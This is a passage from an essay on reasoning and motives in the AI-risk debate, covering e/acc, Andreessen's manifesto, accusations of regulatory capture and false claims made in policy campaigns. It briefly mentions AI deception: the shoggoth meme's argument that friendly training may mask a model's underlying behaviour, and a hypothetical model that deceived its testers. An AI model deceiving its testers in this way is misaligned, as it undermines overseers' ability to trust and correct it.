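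Anderson's test for dialogic irrationality doesn't work well here either, because it requires a claim the person is committed to. Solana writes that e/acc isn't even a movement, "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". Verdon told Fridman that it rests on a fundamental truth about thermodynamics. Neither man contradicts himself, but a supporter who switches between these descriptions as convenient can avoid answering any objection.

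Irony can also lead critics to accuse e/acc unfairly. A reader commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* complains of "smears" that e/acc supporters would accept an AI that kills everyone. The reader says Verdon doesn't expect that to happen, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a reason not to want such an outcome, but it doesn't make the outcome unlikely. Fair critics should look for what Verdon says when he is serious, though he has little reason to complain if his deliberate ambiguity misleads them.

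### Hyperstition

A hyperstition is an idea that people help make true by believing and spreading it. *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere* (Zoda, 2021) takes the concept from the writings of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, Nick Land's group at Warwick, and uses it to study how far-right memes circulate. Verdon applies the concept to optimism. He told Fridman that people who expect a worse future make one more likely, and that he therefore felt a responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". He defined e/acc's goal as getting the whole system of humans, technology, capital and memes "to become self-aware and to hyperstitiously engineer its own growth".

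Some beliefs are self-fulfilling. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If nobody believes that a new technology can work, nobody will invest in it.

But a belief can have good effects and still be false. Suppose a start-up has a 1 percent chance of success if its founders doubt themselves and a 5 percent chance if they are confident. The increase may be an excellent reason to encourage confidence, but confident founders who say "we will succeed" will still be wrong 95 percent of the time, and an investor who believes them will probably lose money.

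Belief can also make an outcome less likely. If drivers believe a road is safe, they may speed up and have more accidents. Whether an AI system will pursue a harmful goal depends on how its developers build, train and test it, and they may test it less if they are confident that it won't. Verdon would say that fear has its own dangers, because frightened people may hand control of AI to a few companies and a government. He could be right, but knowing that beliefs have effects doesn't tell us whether fear or confidence is worse.

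Verdon sincerely thinks the laws of physics make a bigger and better future likely. But he would have a reason to spread optimism even if the evidence for it were weak, so readers can infer very little about the future from his doing so. They have to judge the argument from physics itself, which supports much less than he thinks.

### The case for memes, and risk proponents' own

Every movement needs short ways of stating its views, and a short statement can be accurate. "Correlation is not causation" is a meme that statisticians are happy for people to repeat. Verdon calls memes a vehicle for a message, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that e/acc could have serious debates now that it had grown. Fridman said in his introduction to the interview that e/acc has "an intellectual foundation", despite its fondness for memes.

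It is fair to judge a meme by whether it has an argument behind it, and by that standard e/acc does better than its cartoons suggest. "Accelerate or die" is short for Verdon's argument about competing groups, which has gaps but is available for people to read and dispute. The thermodynamic god does worse because it relies on a leap from a real result in physics to ethics.

People who warn about AI risk use the same methods. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for years, signed his blog Slate Star Codex with his first and middle names, partly to protect his patients and his job. He took the blog down in 2020 because a New York Times reporter planned to publish his surname. Solana compares that case to Verdon's. Anyone who thinks the Times was wrong but Forbes was right to name Verdon needs a reason to treat the cases differently, such as Verdon's undisclosed company.

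One of the best-known memes about AI risk comes from a pseudonymous Twitter user, TetraspaceWest. It shows a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for a language model trained on a huge amount of text, and the mask for the further training that makes it friendly. The meme reflects the argument that training a model to behave pleasantly may change its manner more than whatever produces its behavior. But the picture also suggests that the underlying model is hostile, which the argument doesn't establish. The meme spreads partly because it goes further than the evidence, as effective e/acc memes also do.

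### What to check

A reader of a pseudonymous author should first ask whether the claim depends on trusting the author. If it is an argument that the reader can follow, the missing name hardly matters. If it rests on expertise or inside knowledge, a named expert needs to confirm it. The reader should also check how long the account has existed, whether its owner has left failed predictions up, and whether he says what he does for a living. If he doesn't, it is fairer to treat his interests as unknown than to assume that he has none or is hiding something.

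The best way to assess a meme is to find the longest serious statement of the same idea by someone willing to defend it, and see whether that statement fully supports the meme. If the author says that believing the idea will help make it true, the reader should ask how. It is easy to explain how belief can cause a bank run, but much harder to explain how it would make a machine do what its makers want when it is more capable than they are.

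## Naming opponents as enemies

Andreessen's manifesto has a section titled "The Enemy". It begins with "We have enemies" and adds that they are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". Andreessen then describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that he says has lasted six decades, and gives twelve names for it: existential risk, sustainability, ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management, de-growth, and the limits of growth. The other enemies he lists include stagnation, central planning, monopolies, regulatory capture, the "ivory tower" and speech control.

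The ideas Andreessen names as enemies are hard to see as one campaign. Trust-and-safety teams remove spam and child-abuse images from websites, risk managers try to keep banks from failing, and supporters of de-growth want rich countries to produce less. People who worry about existential risk want to prevent human extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death" that Andreessen links to the campaign. Many of them also fear monopolies and regulatory capture, which he lists as enemies too.

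### Does Andreessen keep to ideas?

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and he keeps to this to some extent. He names no living opponent, promises to explain to people "captured by these zombie ideas" that their fears are unwarranted, and invites everyone to join him. But 404 Media set his line about bad ideas beside his charge that holding back AI is a form of murder, and the two are difficult to reconcile, since only people commit murder. Other entries in his list of enemies also describe people, since an idea can't be "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable" or "frantically trying to justify" its funding.

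Andreessen also says the captured people suffer from *ressentiment*, which he describes as a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage that causes them to hold mistaken values. This is kinder than calling them wicked, but it still lets readers dismiss their objections as bitterness without considering them. Because he doesn't name the people he means, no particular person can show that he is wrong about them.

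Marc Andreessen was more direct in June 2023. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote that month's essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In the essay, which a16z published, he says it isn't enough to impugn people's motives. After a few paragraphs on whether AI could want to kill anyone, he says he will question his opponents' motives anyway because, he says, their position is unscientific and "already calling for physical violence".

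Andreessen probably had in mind Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI risk. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that March that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban. Andreessen was entitled to attack this extreme proposal, but most people who worry about AI had not endorsed it.

Andreessen then offers three explanations for why people warn about AI: some of those who build it want to make their work sound important, professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and the movement as a whole has become an apocalypse cult. To support the last claim, he copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserts phrases about AI in square brackets. The definition could be adapted to his own manifesto in the same way, since he expects an "intelligence takeoff" and calls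 on a devoted group to help bring it about.

Andreessen's explanations for why people worry about AI cover nearly everyone who does. He attributes the fears of people who build AI to a desire for glory, the fears of people who study its dangers for a living to their salaries, and the fears of everyone else to membership in a cult. He allows that some of them are sincere, but his explanations leave almost no one who could be worried for a good reason.

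### "Doomer" and "decel"

A one-word label can also cast opponents as enemies. "Decel" is e/acc's slang for someone who wants to slow technology down, and it echoes "incel", an insulting term for men who can't find a sexual partner. "Doomer" is older and more widely used. In the June essay, Andreessen applies it to people who fear extinction, those who fear hate speech and misinformation, and those who fear mass unemployment, though these groups often disagree about which danger deserves attention.

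The word "doomer" also hides differences among the people it describes. It covers both someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent and wants companies to publish their safety tests, and someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain and wants a worldwide ban. A reader who knows only that someone is a doomer can't tell which position there is to refute, and an argument against the ban may not apply to publishing the tests. Still, every movement needs some name for its opponents, and a few people who fear AI cheerfully call themselves doomers.

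### How a warning protects a belief

C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. People in a bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps only because they get their news from friends who agree with them. People in an echo chamber may hear the other side constantly, but their group has taught them to think of it as dishonest or deluded. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble fairly easily, but it can make things worse in an echo chamber.

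Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group, and that these ghosts will call the group a cult. When outsiders do call it a cult, the leader's prediction has come true, and his followers trust him more. Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) is named for the general technique, in which a speaker makes a claim and also tells the audience to expect contrary evidence that is misleading or already accounted for. Begby thinks this can protect an audience against evidence it hasn't seen yet, and calls the manipulative use of it "epistemic grooming".

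It is a mistake to treat an attack on the manifesto as strong evidence that the critic is corrupt, because honest critics may attack it almost as often. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a certain critic is corrupt, and a corrupt critic would attack the manifesto 95 percent of the time. If the reader assumes that an honest person would attack it only 20 percent of the time, an attack moves the odds of corruption to 95 to 20, or about 83 percent. But honest people who think Andreessen is wrong will attack it too, especially if it accuses them of murder. If they would do so 90 percent of the time, the odds are only 95 to 90, or about 51 percent, and the reader has learned almost nothing.

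A second mistake is to treat independent critics as a single source. Goldman warned novices not to count a guru's followers as separate witnesses, and Nguyen points out that conspiracy theories encourage the opposite error. Suppose five experts independently object to a claim, and each objection doubles the odds that it is false. A reader who starts at even odds ends at 32 to 1. If he believes all five belong to a single demoralization campaign, he counts them once and stops at 2 to 1.

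Intelligent people can make these mistakes. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (Begby) and *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber* (Hales, 2025) both argue that echo chambers can form among people who reason sensibly from what those around them say.

Warnings about other speakers can also be justified. A doctor may warn new parents that they will read online that vaccines cause autism, and explain that the study behind the claim was fraudulent. Begby accepts that such warnings help people make sense of confusing evidence, and Nguyen says we need to distrust some groups. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany was right to distrust most of what he heard. Nguyen objects when people discredit outsiders just for being outsiders, regardless of how reliable they are.

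Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, doubts that the warning itself ever gives anyone a reason to ignore evidence. If a passerby says that others will call a court's decision correct but it was wrong, the listener has mainly learned that people disagree, and should trust the passerby a little less. If a professor of constitutional law says the same thing, the listener can reasonably dismiss what he later hears in a bar, but only because he already had grounds to trust the professor. And he still can't dismiss another professor of equal standing. (Butzer ends by assuring readers that any defense Begby mounts will fail, which is a fair joke.)

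Butzer sets aside warnings that attack the critics' character, which are closer to what Andreessen does, but his point seems to apply to them too. Andreessen's warning deserves as much weight as his judgment of AI researchers, and he isn't an AI researcher himself. Thomas Kelly, another critic of Begby, imagines two experts who each warn against the other, with a coin toss deciding which of them someone meets first. The toss shouldn't determine what that person ends up believing. A reader who found the manifesto convincing can ask whether he would still have found it convincing if he had read a good statement of the opposing case a week earlier.

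None of this shows that e/acc is an echo chamber. On Nguyen's definition, members of an echo chamber must actually trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and they must agree on certain beliefs to join. E/acc had no conditions of joining, and Verdon debated several prominent opponents in public. Andreessen supplied one element of an echo chamber, a story about why the critics say what they say.

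### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's most reasonable argument about motives comes from economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle tried to explain why industries sometimes want governments to impose costly rules on them. He took his title from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more illegal liquor when the legal shops are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also profits the bootleggers.

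Andreessen applies the distinction between Baptists and bootleggers to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are people who would profit from regulation, especially large AI companies that want the government to protect them from smaller competitors. He says that even when the Baptists are right, the bootleggers use them as cover.

This is a serious concern, and Yandle later explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* how to check for it. The clues, he says, are in a rule's details, such as exemptions for existing firms and stricter limits for new ones. His best case is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which led to a requirement that all new coal-fired power plants install expensive scrubbers, even if they burned clean coal. That pleased producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, who would otherwise have lost customers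 to cleaner coal from the West.

But the theory explains why a rule passes, not whether the danger is real. In another of Yandle's examples, the government stopped logging on more than five million acres of federal forest in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own, reported an 81 percent rise in quarterly profits. Weyerhaeuser had a good reason to like the policy, but only research on the owls could show whether they needed the forest.

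### When a charge about motives is evidence

Asking who pays a speaker is legitimate. Anderson and Goldman both treat a financial interest as a reason to trust someone less, though not as a reason to believe the opposite of what he says.

A charge of financial self-interest matters only as far as the listener is relying on the speaker's word. If a safety researcher reports that a model deceived its testers and publishes the test, her salary matters much less because other people can rerun it. It is fair to ask about her salary if she instead says that thirty years of experience have left her with a bad feeling.

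The accuser should also have evidence of the interest besides the opinion itself, such as an investment or a consulting fee. "She must be getting something out of it, or she wouldn't say this" assumes that nobody could hold the opinion honestly. The interest also has to favor the claim. Many safety researchers could earn more by building AI than by warning about it, so some of them have a financial incentive not to warn about it. And if many people with nothing to gain make the same claim, self-interest doesn't explain much about why people make it.

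Accusers substitute a charge about motives for answering an opponent's argument when they treat every possible response as confirmation of the charge. If they call researchers who take money bootleggers and those who refuse it fanatics, no fact about the researchers' finances could count in their favor.

### Andreessen Horowitz's own interests

Andreessen writes that anyone who gets a salary or grants to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger". By that standard, an investor whose firm profits from AI is probably one too. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Dudley (2018) extends Yandle's theory to deregulation and finds the pattern under every kind of administration. In a campaign against AI rules, e/acc's sincere believers could be the Baptists, who give the cause a moral purpose, and a16z could be the Bootlegger, since it stands to make money if the companies it backs face fewer restrictions.

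The firm discloses this through a link to its list of investments, in the standard notice below the manifesto. That is better than what Verdon did in the e/acc notes, which don't mention his company. But Andreessen asks readers to process safety researchers' statements "appropriately" because of who pays them, and doesn't suggest that readers do the same with his own.

Andreessen's investments in AI are a reason to give almost no weight to his unsupported assurance that AI is safe, but they are no reason to discount his arguments. His point about protected cartels would be just as good if it came from someone with no financial stake. The investments are also weak evidence about his sincerity, because we would expect him to have them whether the money shaped his beliefs or his beliefs led him to invest.

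### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, posted an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", responded on X, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge. Reid Hoffman, another technology investor, took the company's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

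Yandle's clues make it possible to test Sacks's accusation. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the dispute seems to have started with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. A company trying to capture its regulator would want a law that spared established firms and burdened newcomers. SB 53 does roughly the reverse, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law is therefore poor evidence for the accusation, although Anthropic might still gain a reputation for responsibility or hope that stricter laws would follow.

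Sacks had a better case in July 2026, when he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was arguing about Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he said treating these models as stolen intellectual property would cripple American developers who build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had started from a Chinese model. Anthropic sells access to models that customers can't download, so it would benefit if such rivals disappeared. Sacks identified a policy, a beneficiary and some likely victims, which gives his opponents specific claims to answer, though whether Chinese companies stole anything is a separate question.

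### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who cofounded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025 in which he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. He also worried that Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, was too close to Pope Leo XIV, because he feared a union of political and religious power. Recordings of the lectures reached the press.

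Part of this is an ordinary political argument. Thiel thinks that frightened people will accept a world government in exchange for safety, and that it would be a tyranny. Verdon has a similar fear, and people who want to slow AI down need to say how they would avoid that outcome. The theology adds nothing to the argument and does some damage. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist deceives people by seeming good, so a critic of technology fits the description better the more reasonable and public-spirited he sounds, which makes the theology a very effective defense against criticism.

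### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that reached 173 million views. Within weeks, Amodei and the heads of other AI companies had endorsed ways of "pacing" AI development, and many lawmakers were calling for regulation.

Sacks responded by telling CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies and opposed requiring government approval of models. People can debate that proposal on its merits. One problem is that a court can't make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he then suggested someone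 had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Even if someone had, that wouldn't show whether Coxon was right about the danger.

President Trump went further and called fears of AI a "hoax", both online and in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so this is a claim that other people don't believe the fears they express. *Pope Leo says AI safety fears are not 'fake news'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a White House official interpreted the remark more narrowly, as saying that Democrats were using AI for political advantage before the midterm elections. Politicians do that with real dangers as well as imaginary ones. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he agreed with Trump, but he said only that the fears go too far, which is an opinion about the size of a risk and doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Huang's company also sells most of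 the chips that AI companies use, so there is good reason to hear his arguments before relying on his opinion.

Pope Leo answered on 28 September that experts' concerns deserved to be taken seriously and were not "fake news". He told reporters that he slept at night, and *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) quotes him as saying "we can't just sit back". He isn't an authority on neural networks either, but he didn't claim to know how large the risk is and pointed to people who study it.

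In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, a report for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) investigated who was attacking safety advocates that month. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, a16z, or political groups that the AI industry supports, and a16z funds some of that advocacy.

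Johnston concludes that the charge of running a paid influence campaign applies to the accusers as well as the accused. He has good evidence that people with an interest in light regulation promoted the story heavily. His evidence that they coordinated is weaker, because unrelated accounts would also have reacted to such a famous thread. He chose accounts that were already promoting the narrative, so he can't tell from his figures what share of all skepticism came from industry. One of his nine "lines of attack" is the argument that existing liability law can do the job of regulation, a policy position that deserves a reply. To his credit, he says that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI and deserve skepticism too. Johnston runs a nonprofit that campaigns against misconduct by AI companies.

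Few of the people in these episodes belong to e/acc. Andreessen adopted the label in 2023, but Sacks, Thiel, Trump and Huang are not known for using it. Thiel was complaining about technological stagnation a decade before the movement existed. Some of the accounts in Johnston's sample belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, and a few were on the left and dismissed talk of extinction as corporate hype. These people share an opponent with e/acc, and sometimes a style of attack, but e/acc's founders aren't responsible for what they say.

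### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the theory that AI companies invent dangers to make money. He considers several versions, in which the companies want to make their products sound powerful, distract people from present harms, or bring about rules that shut out competitors, and he calls all of them "clearly false".

His main evidence is that people outside the companies worry too. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep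 learning, have warned of catastrophe, and Hinton left Google before campaigning about it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

This is the right kind of reply because it shows that the critics don't all speak for one source. It doesn't quite establish Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company employees, which would require comparing the two groups' answers. Few of the survey's respondents are expert forecasters, a weakness it shares with the survey Buterin cited.

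Alexander also argues from timing. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. An interest acquired later can't have caused his earlier belief. The same reasoning applies to people on the other side, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company, but LeCun was dismissing these fears years before he founded it.

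Alexander's evidence works well against Trump's charge that the fear is a hoax, but less well against Yandle's theory, which doesn't require anyone to lie. Amodei may have believed since 2013 that AI is dangerous and still, without noticing, prefer safety rules that suit Anthropic. To find out, someone would have to read the rules he proposes and work out which companies could afford to follow them.

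## False claims in policy campaigns, and who signed them

It can be much easier to prove that a statement was false than that the speaker had a selfish motive. In late 2023, a16z told the British House of Lords and President Biden that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being "black boxes". In 2024, startup founders claimed that a proposed California law could send software developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. For each claim, a reader can ask whether people could check it, whether it was false, whether the speaker corrected it when challenged, and whether the speaker repeated it afterwards.

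### The black-box claim

Andreessen Horowitz's *Written Evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into the technology behind chatbots, defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that academics can't afford to build such models themselves, and that overbearing regulation would help China.

In its evidence, the firm also acknowledged that supporters of safety guidelines often complain about black boxes, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring "the integrity of open-source code models". It made the same claim in an open letter to Biden, which it posted on Twitter on 3 November 2023, four days after he signed an executive order on AI. The signatories were worried that the order would restrict open-source developers, a case they could have made without the claim. In *Open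 Source AI*, McNamara (2023) counted himself among the signatories and summarized the letter without mentioning the claim.

If a bank uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to assess loans, a rejected customer can find out that she was turned down because her income was below a certain figure. A large language model has no such list of rules. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and nobody chooses what any one number stands for. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can read every number and repeat every calculation, and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers mean and how they produce the model's behavior.

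This research had not got far when a16z made its claim. In October 2023 researchers at Anthropic separated the activity of a toy language model's single layer of 512 artificial neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to something recognizable, such as legal language or DNA sequences. Commercial models were vastly larger. In May 2024 the company found millions of features in one of its commercial models, but said they were only a small part of what the model had learned. In 2025 its researchers traced some of the steps by which a newer model reached its answers, but got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can now often find the parts of a model that handle a given idea and adjust them to change its behavior. They still can't fully explain why a leading model does what it does, so the claim is false even today.

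a16z's claim mattered because lawmakers who believed it had one less reason to regulate. The essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes a US Senate policy roadmap, which warned that black boxes "may raise questions" about whether companies are obeying existing laws. For example, if the law requires a lender to explain its decisions, a lender that can't explain them may be breaking it.

### How critics responded

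*Lies and deception*, an article that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote in 2024, quotes the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability research calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". In *Links For February 2024*, Scott Alexander wrote that no AI researcher would support the claim. He concluded that a16z either didn't understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury.

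Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, was angrier. In *AI #46*, from January 2024, he called the evidence to the Lords "fraud" and said he wanted someone jailed for it. On 17 January he withdrew the remark about prison, adding a note that he had written it in haste. He stood by the charge of deliberate fraud, and he too called it perjury. "Perjury" is probably the wrong word, because witnesses don't normally submit written evidence to parliamentary committees under oath. Deliberately misleading a committee can, however, be a contempt of Parliament.

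Some people have wondered whether AI companies encouraged such claims by overselling their own research. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, told the New York Times in May 2024 that what had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock", though he also said that many other challenges remained. His remark can't explain the letter to Biden, which came six months earlier.

### Who signed the letter, and what they conceded

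Andreessen signed the letter to Biden along with his a16z cofounder Ben Horowitz and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm. Signatories from outside the firm included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video games *Doom* and *Quake*.

By early June 2024, both Carmack and Casado had admitted on Twitter that the claim was false. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. Lovely and his coauthor report that Casado still had the claim pinned on Twitter several months after retracting it. Neither Casado nor a16z responded to their request for comment.

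People following the argument on Twitter could see these admissions, but the president and the Lords committee probably didn't see them. The firm doesn't appear to have corrected either document. A correction in June would have been too late for the committee, which had published its report on 2 February, but Mowshowitz and others were already objecting in January, when a correction could still have reached it in time.

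The firm seems to have stopped making the claim. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) defended open-source models in a letter to a California senator that August, but said only that governments and the public can evaluate them "in a more transparent manner". That is reasonable, because outsiders can run many more tests on a model they can download.

LeCun doesn't seem to have publicly defended or withdrawn the claim. He helped invent the kind of network it was about, so he was better placed than almost anyone to see that it was wrong. His signature also gave the president's staff a reason to believe it. But people often sign open letters because they support the main request, without agreeing with every sentence. When Gary Marcus signed a letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, he said that it wasn't perfect but that its spirit was right. LeCun may have felt the same way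 about a letter defending open-source AI, or he may not have read it closely. It would be unfair to say that he wrote the claim or knew it was false when he signed.

### The jail claim

The California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them and take steps to prevent catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

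Fortune (2024) named LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the opponents, along with a16z, Y Combinator, large technology companies and open-source organizations. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a16z set up a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives.

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" in a letter against the bill that it organized for startup founders to sign. Local News Matters reports that more than 130 founders signed it. The claim from a16z was more careful, saying that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers".

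The possibility of jail came from a certificate that developers had to sign under penalty of perjury. In it, a developer had to describe the serious harms that a model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that its safety measures wouldn't prevent them. A developer who broke the safety rules faced civil penalties, which could ruin a company but didn't include jail. Andreessen Horowitz put the fines at 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The state's attorney general could also ask a court to have the model shut down or deleted.

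Wiener made this point in a 1 July letter to the bill's critics. He compared the certificate to a tax return or a driver's license application, where people also commit perjury only if they lie. He wrote that honest mistakes and wrong predictions about a model wouldn't be perjury. He called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false".

### The best case for a16z's reading

The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied to Wiener on 2 August. He agreed that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but said that California's standard is "willfulness", which he defined as a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question. He argued that those facts would be vague, because an executive would have to swear to the size of harms that hadn't happened and the chance that safety measures would fail. If she left out a terrible but unlikely outcome, he said, a prosecutor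 might later accuse her of lying.

Ramaswamy expected lawyers to tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. He cited research that found analysts make worse decisions when financial disclosures exceed a certain amount. He added that startups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers, whereas large companies already employ plenty. To his knowledge, no government had ever made software developers certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before selling it.

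The points about cost and useless paperwork are good reasons to object to the certificate, even if nobody ever went to jail. His legal argument is weaker. The jury instructions he cites define "willfully" and "knowingly" for crimes in general, but California's perjury statute also requires that a person state something he knows to be false, which an executive who never thought of a danger hasn't done.

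He could have made a better argument from another section of the state's penal code, which treats an unqualified statement of something a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. Suppose an executive certifies that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. If her staff tested it carefully and it later turns out that it can, she made an honest mistake. If she had seen test results showing that it can, she committed perjury. If nobody had tested the model, a prosecutor might have a case against her, though she could have avoided the problem by writing that the company hadn't tested for this. Her offense would be claiming knowledge she didn't have, which is different from failing to anticipate misuse.

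Wiener also exaggerated when he wrote that the bill didn't apply to startups. Ramaswamy replied that several startups in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train their models. Few people would call these small businesses, but they are startups, and the bill could have covered them.

In mid-August Wiener replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties, which left no criminal penalties in the bill. On 27 September, Brookings (2024) listed the meaning of perjury among the things that opponents had misrepresented. The list covers the bill's whole history, so it doesn't show that anyone was still making the jail claim by then.

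### Grading the claims

a16z also said that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous purposes in the bill. But the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In his August reply, Ramaswamy quoted most of that clause and complained that it was too vague. He may be right, but the words he quoted refute the firm's earlier claim, which he didn't mention.

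| Claim | Could people check it? | Was it false? | Did the speaker correct it? | Did the speaker repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent advances have "resolved" the black-box issue (a16z and cosignatories) | Yes, by asking interpretability researchers | Yes | Partly: Casado and Carmack admitted the error, but apparently nobody corrected the documents | Not in any known new document, but Casado kept it pinned |
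| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse (Y Combinator and founders) | Yes, in the bill and the perjury statute | Yes | Apparently not | Unclear |
| The bill creates criminal liability "in some cases" (a16z) | Yes, in the bill | No, but it misleads readers who don't know that the crime is lying | No, the firm defended it | Yes, with reasons |
| Developers must prove that models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes (a16z) | Yes, in the bill | Yes | No, but the firm switched to a different objection | Not in its August reply |

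Other statements in the campaign were predictions that nobody could check against the bill's text. The Nation (2024) quotes LeCun asking in June whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". Lovely and his coauthor accuse Li of arguing "falsely" that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate the open-source community. Li may have misunderstood that requirement, and they fairly complain that she didn't disclose a16z's investment in her company. But the effect on open-source developers was a prediction, and because the bill was vetoed, neither her prediction nor LeCun's can be tested.

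### Lying, carelessness and advocacy

A liar says something he believes is false and wants others to believe it. A careless speaker doesn't check his claims when the occasion calls for it. An advocate picks the true or arguable points that help his side. All three can mislead an audience, but accusing someone of lying requires evidence about what he believed.

Mowshowitz thought it was obvious that a16z knew its claim about black boxes was false. That is possible, but carelessness explains the evidence at least as well. The firm says it has invested in nearly 100 companies that develop AI, so it had plenty of people to ask. But a liar would have had little reason to choose a claim that any specialist could refute and that the argument for open-source models didn't need. Whoever wrote it may have confused being able to download a model with being able to understand it. Carmack's explanation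 also shows how prominent people can sign a false statement without anyone checking it.

After Casado admitted the error, he kept displaying a claim he knew was false, which carelessness doesn't explain. This is more serious than the original mistake, and we can see that without guessing what anyone believed in 2023. It fits one of Anderson's signs of dishonesty, making misleading statements.

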